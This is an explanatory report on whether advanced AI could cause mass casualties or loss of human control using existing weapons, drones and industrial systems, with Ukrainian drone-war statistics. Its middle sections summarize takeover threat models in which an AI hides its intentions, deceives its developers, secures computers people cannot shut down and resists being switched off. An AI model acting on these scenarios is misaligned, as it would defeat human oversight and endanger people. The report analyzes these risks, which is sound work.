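# Physical harm from advanced AI using existing conventional technology

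## What counts as existing technology and as mass physical harm

An AI system can act on the physical world only through machines that accept its commands or people who do what it asks. Armies and companies already own machines that take commands from software, including armed drones, vehicles, factory robots and industrial control systems (the computers that run physical processes such as power grids, water works and chemical plants). People disagree about whether a highly capable AI system could cause mass physical harm with these machines or would first have to invent something. If it had to invent its weapons, it would need research, testing and a way to build them, each of which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

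### Conventional technology

Conventional technology here means weapons, vehicles, robots and industrial systems already in production. New technology means anything that does not yet exist in usable form, such as molecular nanotechnology (machines that would assemble things molecule by molecule) or a weapon that an AI would have to invent. Software is harder to classify. A drone already in production still counts as conventional if someone loads better guidance software onto it, and whether that software is good enough is a separate question.

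Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons fall outside the definition, although some of them already exist. Including them would make it trivial to show that existing technology can cause mass harm, since nuclear arsenals can kill millions of people, but would not show whether drones or attacks on power grids can. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that these weapons also have their own treaties, agencies and export controls. This report uses them only for comparison, when someone claims that a conventional weapon kills on a similar scale.

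"Conventional" weapons include some that cause severe harm. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to the news outlet Anews, and its member states are now negotiating over autonomous weapons under the same treaty.

### Three outcomes

"Mass casualties" means thousands of deaths or more from one attack or campaign, though this threshold is a convention. In the Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn treats any threshold for "mass destruction" as arbitrary, whether one thousand casualties or two thousand. He cites a review by Seth Carus that found twenty definitions of "weapons of mass destruction" within the US government.

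Loss of human control is a state in which people can no longer overrule or remove whoever holds power, whether that is an AI or a group using one. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, uses the term somewhat more narrowly. According to ASIS International's summary, the report describes a hypothesized case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The definition here also includes a junta that rules through AI systems that obey it perfectly. Extinction means the death of every human being.

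Mass killing, loss of human control over AI, and a group's permanent seizure of power are separate outcomes. Evidence for one is usually not evidence for another, though people often treat it that way. Conventional weapons killed thousands of civilians in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, but human commanders gave the orders throughout, so proof that machines can kill on that scale does not show that humans would lose control of them. A group that handed its police and army to AI systems might make itself impossible to remove while causing very few deaths, so a low death toll would not show that people could still remove it.

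Extinction would be harder still to cause. A campaign that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave some 80 million people alive, many of them in places that are hard to reach. The attacker would have to find them all and keep its machines running while it searched. Evidence that an attacker could kill a thousand people therefore does little to show that it could kill everyone. Likewise, showing that drones could never exterminate humanity would not show that they could never kill a hundred thousand people.

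### Misuse, accident and misaligned AI

Suppose an armed drone fleet fires on a crowd. This is misuse if a commander or a terrorist wanted those deaths and used an AI system to cause them. It is an accident if the software misidentified the crowd as a military column. It is a case of misaligned AI if the system directing the fleet was pursuing a goal that its developers and users did not intend, and the attack served that goal.

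Official vocabularies cover the first two better than the third. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Its definition of "failure" includes human error, coding errors, jamming and enemy cyber-attacks. The glossary has no separate term for a system with an aim of its own. The International AI Safety Report likewise groups unreliable behaviour and possible loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from "malicious use", according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

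Distinguishing accidents from misalignment matters in practice because a misaligned AI might have a reason to prevent operators from switching it off, since that would end its pursuit of its goal. A faulty target classifier has no such reason, so operators who notice the accident can switch the system off. Misuse differs from both because the AI has willing human helpers, who can buy the machines, supply the passwords and repair what breaks. The categories can overlap. For example, an intruder who feeds false data to an autonomous weapon deliberately causes what its owners will experience as an accident.

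### Steps of weapon autonomy

Weapons differ in how much of an attack a person carries out. With a remotely piloted weapon, a human operator steers throughout and decides when to strike. One example is the FPV drone used in the war in Ukraine, a small, cheap aircraft that usually flies only once. The pilot sees through the drone's camera, and flying it requires a working radio link and the pilot's full attention.

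Last-mile guidance removes part of that burden. Onboard software steers the drone to a target that a human has already chosen, so the attack can continue after the radio link fails. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that can circle over an area before it dives), had this ability, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The U.S. Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator still decides which targets to engage.

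A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This capability is older than the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The V2U, a much newer Russian drone, can use AI to find and attack targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Kallenborn defines the term more narrowly, reserving "fully autonomous" for weapons that both choose their own targets and move themselves, which excludes a ship's automatic defensive gun.

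A drone swarm is several drones that coordinate with one another to reach a shared objective. A weapon can coordinate with others without selecting its own targets, and vice versa, though most accounts of autonomy put swarms last. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to recognize and track targets and hunt as a team under one operator. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. Large swarms are worrying because this final decision becomes harder to preserve as the number of drones grows.

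The step from last-mile guidance to full autonomy matters most for mass harm. As long as a person must pick every target, the number of attacks depends on the number of willing and trained people. That limit largely disappears once a person can specify a kind of target and leave the rest to software. The American directive draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons at this point. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its operator selects a specific target group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not if the operator selects a whole class of targets, such as one model of tank. Some cases are still hard to classify. Just Security discusses a hypothetical swarm that arrives after its target formation has scattered, and whether it may then hunt for the individual tanks.

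Diplomats have settled on a similar distinction between a group and a class, but they frame it in terms of capability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, characterized these as weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted a final report with an agreed characterization by consensus in September 2026, according to the preparatory transcript for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries were behind it. In a second United Nations transcript, the chair explained that whether a system fits the characterization depends on what it can do, not on its primary function or the purpose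 of its design.

The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon's owners intend it to engage, and some weapons that could act alone count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine limits how they are used. That may be sensible for ordinary military purposes, but capability is the better test for judging an AI threat. A rule that a person must approve each strike protects people only while whoever controls the weapon follows it, and an AI that had taken control would have no obligation to do so.

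### Five conditions for a catastrophe

A catastrophe by conventional means would have to meet five conditions.

1. **Suitable machines exist.** Factories must already produce weapons, vehicles, robots or industrial systems that can kill on the scale in question, and in sufficient numbers. A prototype is not enough.
2. **Software can direct them.** It must navigate, find people and coordinate many machines outside a test range, while the people in question hide or fight back. Kallenborn, in the Modern War Institute article, doubts that software can reliably tell lawful targets from civilians, down to the difference between a rifle and a rake. That is a serious obstacle for an army that respects the law of war. For an attacker who does not care whom it kills, it hardly matters.
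3. **The AI gains control of them.** Armed forces might hand control over, the AI might take it by hacking, or people might act for the AI because it has persuaded, paid or deceived them. The first route is no longer hypothetical as a matter of doctrine: the Pentagon's revised targeting guidance envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a case of misuse, the human user supplies the control.
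4. **Labour and industry sustain the effort.** Drones need batteries, munitions and repair, and the AI itself needs electricity and working computers. People do most of this work today.
5. **Defences fail.** These include counter-drone measures (jamming, interception, physical barriers and directed energy) as well as cruder responses such as cutting the power to the computers on which the AI runs. Some defences are cheap. If small killer drones became common, Kallenborn suggests, states might simply hang nets everywhere.

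All five conditions must hold together, so strong evidence for one of them, usually the first, is not enough. How demanding each condition is depends on the outcome. A single attack that kills thousands could use existing stocks and end before any machine needed repair or replacement, in which case labour and industry would scarcely matter. For extinction they may matter most, because the machines would have to keep working after the people who maintain them had died. Loss of human control depends mostly on whether the AI can gain control of the machines and whether defences fail, and the machines might never need to fire.

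The five conditions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would also be a mistake. An AI good enough to coordinate thousands of drones against an adaptive enemy is probably also better than average at getting hold of them. Conversely, a government that saw an attack coming might protect its networks, ground its drones and guard its power stations all at once.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

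The newest measurements of AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools with little supervision) bear mainly on whether software could direct machines and whether an AI could gain control of them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task an AI can complete by the time a skilled human would need. It estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). By May the figure for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about 16 hours, but the AI critic Gary Marcus stresses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this means success half the time, on software tasks only. Progress has probably quickened since. In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's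 models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Everyday work is a harder test, and the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's internal data, that agents manage much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks imply. The International AI Safety Report judged in February that AI systems could not yet bring about loss of control, Computer Weekly reports, but that was before the stronger models of the spring and after. These figures provide almost no evidence about labour and industry, because an agent that can finish two days of programming may not be able to keep a drone factory running.

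## The argument that an AI would not need new weapons

Early writing about AI catastrophe mostly assumed that the AI would win by inventing something. More recently, several writers have argued that it could win with ordinary weapons if it had enough of them or used them cleverly enough. Most of these writers still include biological weapons, or machines that nobody makes yet, so their arguments show less about conventional technology than they first appear to.

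### Winning by invention

The best-known version of the older account comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in practically every kind of thinking. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He calls one of these a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Technology research is on the list partly because it would give the AI military force.

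Bostrom describes a takeover in four stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then does most of that work itself and becomes far more capable. Next it prepares in secret, behaving well for as long as people could still stop it. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can resist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk from superintelligence, also expects a secret stage. In MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the AI gives its developers no cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed.

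Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the best-known example of a new weapon an AI might build. In the version quoted in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, the AI gets an unwitting person to do a little laboratory work, which produces a microscopic factory. The factory builds machines the size of bacteria. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and strike at a set time. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound" model, meaning that a sufficiently capable AI could do at least this well and might find something better.

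The invented weapon solves three problems for the AI. It can be produced quickly, because the machines copy themselves and nobody has to build more factories. It stays secret until it strikes. It also frees the AI from depending on people such as miners and lorry drivers, because the machines run on sunlight and air. An AI limited to conventional technology would have to solve each problem another way. Manufacturing tens of thousands of armed drones takes factories and time, unless the AI can seize existing ones, and large orders leave records. If the people who run the power grid died, the AI's own computers would eventually stop.

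Sceptics have raised two objections to this account. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence would be to a human as a human is to a mouse, but Davis asks whether the relation between an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. The writer Kevin Kelly objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. He argues that no amount of thinking about existing data can replace the experiments that show how something works. *Set Sail For Fail?* accepts this as a good argument but adds that an AI could earn money online, lease premises and hire people to run the experiments. This would be slower, but it might still stay secret for long enough.

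Kelly's objection applies mainly to invention, because an AI that used drones already in service would not have to find out whether they work. Davis's objection is broader, because intelligence might not lead to power even with existing weapons.

*Set Sail For Fail?* tries to make the case for AI risk without any of the contested inventions. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI cannot improve itself much, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. The AI still has advantages over people in speed, memory and planning, but any weapon it designed would look familiar to present-day engineers. The essay still finds plenty of risk, though it gives the AI an explicitly destructive goal from the start. One of the main routes it examines is biological weapons, chosen partly because they are the closest existing thing to nanotechnology, so its argument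 is not limited to conventional weapons.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He thinks that Bostrom's account may well be right but that the danger does not depend on it. AI systems no cleverer than people could win, he argues, if there were enough of them. The argument has six premises, which he does not number himself:

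1. Developers build an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do.
2. Copies of this AI try to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another. Karnofsky simply stipulates this and leaves the reasons to later essays.
3. Running the AI costs far less than training it, so hundreds of millions of copies soon exist.
4. The copies earn money and find ways to use computers more efficiently. Both lead to more copies, until their numbers rival humanity's.
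5. Some copies secure computers that people cannot switch off, for example by recruiting human allies or by deceiving the company that runs them.
6. From this base they gather enough military equipment and technology to overpower everyone else.

The third premise rests on a calculation, which uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky supposes that training takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run a single copy for

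10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for one year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The comparison understates the labour available because the copies would not sleep. If a human works 2,000 hours a year, 300 million copies running around the clock would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people.

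The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing power needed for training and the computing power needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much, which is Cotra's central estimate, there would be 30 million copies. But her central assumptions also increase the computing power needed for training, and Karnofsky notes that using them throughout would raise his figure. The calculation also assumes that the developer still has the hardware after training or can pay for as much again, which seems reasonable for a company that has just built something so valuable.

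Some of these assumptions have held up well. Companies still train a model once, at great expense, and then run many copies of it. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a later essay on how AI could spread dangerous weapons, cites an estimate that OpenAI alone could already run the equivalent of 7 million human workers. That is about a fortieth of Karnofsky's figure, and current AI systems cannot yet do everything a remote worker can. His expectation that AI systems might operate military equipment also looks less speculative than it did in 2022, given the Pentagon's revised targeting guidance.

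Other assumptions are less secure. Newer models often spend a lot of computation on a single hard task, so each working copy needs more of it than a simple ratio suggests. The first premise is much closer to true than it was in 2022, but AI agents are still unreliable on long tasks. Nobody has tested the last three premises at anything like the scale he has in mind.

The fifth premise is the most disputed, since people could respond to an attack by switching off the computers. Karnofsky grants that this makes things harder for the AI but finds it only slightly reassuring. *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that it is a stronger defence, because large models need so much memory that they can run usefully only in large data centres. An AI therefore could not hide on millions of home computers, and defenders would have relatively few sites to protect. Carl Shulman, a researcher who reviewed the essay,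 replied that spreading a model across many machines is more feasible than the essay suggests, and that an intruder might use part of a data centre without its owners noticing. The essay's author conceded that shrinking the models might also weaken the argument.

Karnofsky also considers two ways people might stop the AIs earlier. The first is a balance of power, with many companies and governments having their own AI systems. He answers that this would not help if the AI systems sided with one another, which follows from his second premise but needs a separate defence in the real world. The second is that people would see warning signs. He expects some, but points out that civil wars and revolutions also give warning and still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning. The comparison is imperfect because a civil war divides the population, while an AI takeover would threaten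 nearly everyone and so give rival governments a reason to cooperate, though they might not do so in time.

The argument's sixth premise goes beyond conventional technology. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could build large amounts of military equipment, hack other people's equipment, research advanced weapons such as biological ones, or combine these methods. The essay therefore gives considerably more support to the claim that superintelligence is unnecessary than to the claim that conventional weapons would be enough. Without advanced weapons research, the copies would have to manufacture conventional weapons or seize them. Their numbers would help with both, since 300 million remote workers can plan, trade, write software and pilot drones, but they would need people or robots for physical work such as loading lorries.

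His definition of defeat also covers very different outcomes, in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Containment would be a loss of human control, and it might require far fewer weapons than extinction.

### Ordinary weapons and an extraordinary strategist

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay from 2023, comes closer to a purely conventional argument. Its title contrasts the AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films with a real computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing technicians false information. The essay holds that "magical" technologies such as nanotechnology are unnecessary, because fairly straightforward advances in drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and robots would be enough to kill people en masse. On this view, weapons are plentiful, but there has been no strategist able to deploy many of them together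 and carry out a worldwide coup.

The essay's main historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. The conquistadors had better weapons and more resistance to disease, but they won through ordinary attacks and sieges, and a few big advantages were enough to upset a fragile political balance. The example supports the claim about strategy, since the Spaniards also relied on large armies of indigenous allies. It is less helpful on weapons, because smallpox killed a great many of the defenders and no conventional weapon available to an AI would work like that.

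The essay then describes a scenario that could unfold over years. A superintelligent AI advises the company that built it and secretly gains influence over the company's rivals. It encourages people to build useful robots, which competing countries adopt in their economies and armed forces because falling behind would be dangerous. By the time the AI attacks, it controls the information that people would use to notice what it is doing. The AI therefore has the same three advantages that nanotechnology gave it in the older account. It stays hidden by being useful, it no longer needs people because they have automated the economy themselves, and its final attack can be quick because the machines are already in place.

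Only some of this is conventional technology. Armed drones and cyberweapons exist, as do the weapons countries would use in another of the essay's scenarios, in which the AI provokes a war and manipulates both sides into an outcome that is disastrous for each. But the biological weapons fall outside the definition used here, and robots that could run an economy without people did not exist in 2023. The essay's example of such a robot is Tesla's Optimus, a humanoid then in development. The essay also describes home printers that could make attack drones, but nobody sells such printers. Even its summary refers to advances in weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying that existing weapons are enough.

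The order of events matters more than the list of weapons. In the essay's story, people first lose control through deception and dependence, and die later. The essay suggests that by then there are probably many ways to kill them, and that the hard part is automating the economy. That is plausible, but it makes the claim about ordinary weapons less informative, because an AI that already ran the world's armies and factories could obviously kill with them. A government deciding what to guard would want to know whether an AI could use such weapons to gain control, and the essay says little about that because its AI gains control by other means.

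One reader's comment on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes how AI systems could cause mass deaths without weapons. If they ran most of the world's food production, energy and logistics, they could let these fail. Everything except the AI could be conventional technology. This would require people to have given AI systems that much control, with no working way to take it back.

### Why has nobody done this already?

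One objection is that if existing weapons were enough, someone would have used them in this way during the decades people have had them. The objection fails for mass casualties, because people have already caused them with existing technology. On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people by using airliners as weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, the perpetrators of the genocide killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The objection is much stronger for the other two outcomes, since nobody has used conventional weapons to make themselves permanently impossible to remove worldwide, let alone to kill everyone.

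Part of the explanation is that few people want to destroy civilization, and those who do have rarely been competent enough to try. *AI and Cheap Weapons* cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had plenty of money but failed in its attempts at mass killing because it lacked technical expertise. The cult pursued chemical and biological weapons, not conventional ones, so the case is only a comparison, but it illustrates that people who want to kill on a large scale seldom have the ability to do it. An AI could give them that ability, which would make misuse more dangerous even if people's motives did not change.

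A misaligned AI is harder to predict, because its motives need not resemble a person's. It might resist being switched off, but a commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* doubts that it would have an overwhelming reason to kill. The commenter argues that individuals could offer no significant resistance once humanity had lost power, and that the AI might keep some people for work. *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that an AI would at first need people to obtain anything physical, so it would have little reason to begin with mass killing. Both arguments bear more on extinction than on loss of control, because an AI might want control even if it had no interest in killing anyone.

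Deterrence also restrains states, because a government that attacked everyone would expect retaliation against its own cities. An AI might have no population to protect, so that threat would not deter it. It would still have computers to lose, and a failed attack might lead people to shut it down for good. In MIRI's outline, the AI therefore waits until it is confident of success. Such deterrence works only while people can still destroy the AI and know that it is responsible. Karnofsky thinks the AI might eventually deter governments instead, by building up enough weapons and human allies that they would hesitate to attack it, as they already hesitate to attack many small countries.

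An AI would most change the need for willing participants. Large campaigns of violence have always needed many people, including soldiers, pilots, clerks and mechanics, and some of them refuse orders, desert or warn the other side. Copies of an AI could replace most of those who plan, watch screens or steer machines. If the copies all had the same goal, none of them would desert. A shared goal is not guaranteed, because systems trained by different companies might have different goals, and even small differences could make them unreliable allies. Mechanics and drivers would be harder to replace, so the AI would still need either human helpers or capable robots.

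Another reason, less discussed in these essays, is that other people have the same weapons. Countries with large drone fleets have not conquered the world, because their rivals also have drones, jammers and air defences. In the older account, the AI avoided this obstacle because only it had nanotechnology. An AI with conventional weapons would need some advantage that the existence of these weapons does not provide, such as greater numbers, surprise, better coordination or control of its opponents' machines.

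Much depends on how much better an AI could plan. *Set Sail For Fail?* is sceptical of the more extreme claims, such as that some set of actions could reliably start a civil war in a chosen country, because the real world is too noisy to predict that far. Hitler's rise, sometimes offered as proof of what persuasion can do, could have failed at many points, and it depended on a national sense of humiliation that he had not created. But the essay also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that small advantages can be decisive in competition. An investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year can make a fortune, and a chess player who chooses slightly better moves will win almost every game. Both points can be true, because an AI might be unable to foresee how a war would go and still win it by making somewhat better decisions every hour, provided that it survived its early mistakes.

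The historical record is good evidence against a small group of people seizing the world with ordinary weapons, but weaker evidence against an AI doing so. It would be weakest against an AI that already controlled a large share of the machines, because that AI would not need people to take part and would already have overcome its rivals.

### Making weapons cheaper

*AI and Cheap Weapons* accepts that AI systems could be parts of weapons, but suggests that they might contribute most to insecurity through research that finds cheaper and more lethal ways of causing catastrophic damage. Its two main concerns are that AI can design such weapons and that the AI needed to design them will keep getting cheaper. Together, these would put means of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Those people could be fully in control of their AI, so this is mostly a theory of misuse, although the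 essay also discusses superintelligent AI that escapes control.

On this view, whether an AI needs new weapons is partly irrelevant, because an AI that could make better ones cheaply would have good reason to do so even if existing weapons were enough. Kelly's point about experiments still applies, but least to changes that are mostly software, because programmers can test much of their work in simulation. Research that improves an existing machine is the most likely to matter early and the hardest to classify as old or new.

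Drones are hard to classify as either existing or new weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* lists them under "new superweapons", but begins with drones already used in Ukraine. It reports that attacks in which only 20 per cent of the drones got through knocked out a third of the country's electrical grid in a week. It then describes AI navigation, which would let drones pursue moving targets and make jamming less effective, followed by large coordinated swarms and finally drones the size of insects. An existing drone with better navigation is still a conventional weapon, whereas an armed drone the size of a bee would be new technology. Swarms lie in between, because the aircraft exist but the software to coordinate very large numbers of them in combat may not yet be good enough.

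The essay also describes current drones as mostly limited to fixed targets, which is somewhat dated, since pilots in Ukraine regularly use FPV drones against moving vehicles. If anything, this supports the argument that an AI would not need new weapons, because cheap drones with human pilots already do part of what the essay predicts for future AI.

The two views lead to different policies. If the danger lies in existing machines, governments should keep people in control of weapons, factories and other dangerous equipment. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* agrees and argues for regulating how people use AI rather than how intelligent it is. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues for screening AI models and controlling their release, because a model that can help design weapons may spread to anyone once it leaks. Neither policy would replace the other. Even if existing drones were guarded, someone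 could design a new weapon next year, and controlling the best models would not secure a drone fleet that an army has already connected to one.

The essay also argues that AI assistance lowers the cost of a weapon most when expertise is the main expense, and much less when the main expense is materials and heavy industry, as with enriching uranium for nuclear weapons. Most conventional weapons also depend on heavy industry. An AI with complete knowledge of tanks, for example, would still need a factory to build them. Small drones are an exception. They are cheap and already produced in very large numbers, but each one usually needs a trained pilot, whose work software could take over.

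## What armed drones can already do

Most of the evidence about what small armed drones can do comes from the war in Ukraine. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that in that war a drone costs $500, drones cause 80 per cent of casualties, and 75 per cent of some types never reach their targets. Each figure is roughly right for some drones or some months, but figures from official and military sources are more mixed.

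### Production and price

Ukraine's armed forces expected to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, 2025). Figures for 2026 vary, partly because they measure different things. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026), while a deputy defence minister planned for just over 7 million drones of all kinds (Online.UA, *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*, 2026). Independent analysts expected 5 to 6 million (TechRadar, *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*, 2026).

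Deliveries are better evidence than capacity, which is what factories could build if someone paid for it. By October 2026 the defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). That is a rise of almost 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline. Growth that fast suggests the analysts' estimate may be too low.

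Less is known about Russian output. TechRadar reports that Ukrainian intelligence estimates it at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, but an enemy's estimate deserves some caution. Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commands Ukraine's armed forces, says that Russia also makes more than 400 long-range drones a day, according to Adevărul's *Premieră pe câmpul de luptă* (2026). That would be nearly 150,000 a year.

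Choussat's price of $500 is realistic for a basic FPV drone, for which Ukrainian manufacturers have usually quoted a few hundred dollars. The long-range drones that Russia sends against cities, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The $500 also covers only the aircraft, and someone has to find the target first. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that a reconnaissance drone team may need up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment. Jack Watling studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, and bases his paper on visits to Ukrainian units.

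### Casualties and misses

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones destroyed over 80 per cent of Russian targets, which include vehicles and equipment. This differs from the similar claim that drones cause 80 per cent of casualties. Latvia's intelligence service, in a report published the same day as his statement, attributed 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries to drones. Both figures appear in hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026).

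In September 2026, the Ukrainian General Staff recorded 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded, 32,739 of them (about 71 per cent) by drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Ukraine does not publish a comparable breakdown of its own losses, so the share for both armies together is uncertain.

Ukrainian units may overcount hits because they earn points for verified ones and can exchange the points for more drones. The defence ministry says it has video of every hit, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (Lidovky.cz, 2026) reports a NATO estimate of 455,000 Russian casualties since the start of 2026. Ukraine attributes 302,000 casualties to its drones between January and late October, or about two thirds of NATO's total. The two counts may not cover the same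 months or the same kinds of wound, but this rough comparison does not suggest that Ukraine's figure is far off.

Drones under human control have therefore almost certainly caused mass casualties already, but this took an enormous number of flights. Ukrainian units flew about 339,000 drone missions in December 2025, according to Syrskyi, and Ukraine confirmed just over 33,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded by all weapons that month. That is more than ten missions per casualty, though many of the flights carried cameras or supplies. The victims were mostly soldiers near the front. Watling found that most FPV kills occurred within three kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions.

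Loss rates depend heavily on the type of drone. In an earlier RUSI study (February 2025), Watling and Nick Reynolds reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so Choussat's 75 per cent is reasonable for those, but it is too low for long-range drones. Only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russia's do no better against well-defended cities. On the night of 2 June 2026 it launched 656 long-range drones and 33 of them (5 per cent) hit something, according to Ukrainian figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). Of the 73 missiles it fired that night, 33 got through. Russia usually mixes decoys with its armed drones, so the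 failure rate of the armed ones alone may be lower.

A drone can hit its target without destroying it. Watling reports that a suitably modified armoured vehicle can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable. FPV drones are far more dangerous to people in the open than to anyone behind armour or under netting.

These failures raise the cost of each hit. If one in five $500 drones hits its target, each hit costs $2,500 in aircraft, and if one in ten does, each hit costs $5,000. That is still cheap for an army. A million drones would therefore achieve perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 hits against a defended enemy, unless someone finds a way to make them miss less often.

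### What the pilot does and what software adds

Even a short delay in the video can make an FPV drone uncontrollable, so pilots need a very fast connection and, according to Watling, have to stay in one place while they fly. The enemy can then find and attack them. Pilots also limit how many targets can be hit. Watling observed that Ukrainian drone teams can see far more targets than they can hit. Russia is trying to solve this by adding people to its separate drone force, which had about 80,000 members at the start of 2026, Adevărul reports, and which Russia planned to double within the year.

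With last-mile guidance, the pilot still finds and marks the target, but software takes over for the final seconds. Both armies now use this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decided whether to use it.

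How much the software helps is disputed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, found that it raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). One or two drones were often enough for an attack that had needed eight or nine. CSIS also reported a guidance module that sells for $50 to $100, while Choussat gives a price of $500. If both CSIS findings hold generally, an army could multiply its hits by four or more for a modest extra cost per drone.

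Ukrainian commanders gave Watling a quite different account in August 2025. One said his pilots would never use the software while they had a video feed, because for most targets it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness". The exceptions were objects with a regular outline, such as antennas and air-defence systems.

The two accounts may be compatible. A good pilot with clear video probably does better than the software. But many pilots are inexperienced and many lose the video before impact, and for them even mediocre guidance is a large improvement. CSIS also interviewed manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high figures. The ministry's tenfold increase suggests that the software has improved or spread since Watling's interviews, but it does not show what share of guided drones now hit their targets.

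Jamming pushes both armies towards more autonomous drones because it can cut the link between pilot and drone and block satellite navigation. Flying a drone on a long fibre-optic cable protects the link from jamming but still requires a pilot. A drone can instead navigate without satellites by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground, and it does not need a pilot's signal if it can recognize its target itself. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this navigation method in the 1980s (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, 2026), and cheap cameras and processors have since made it affordable for a weapon that flies once.

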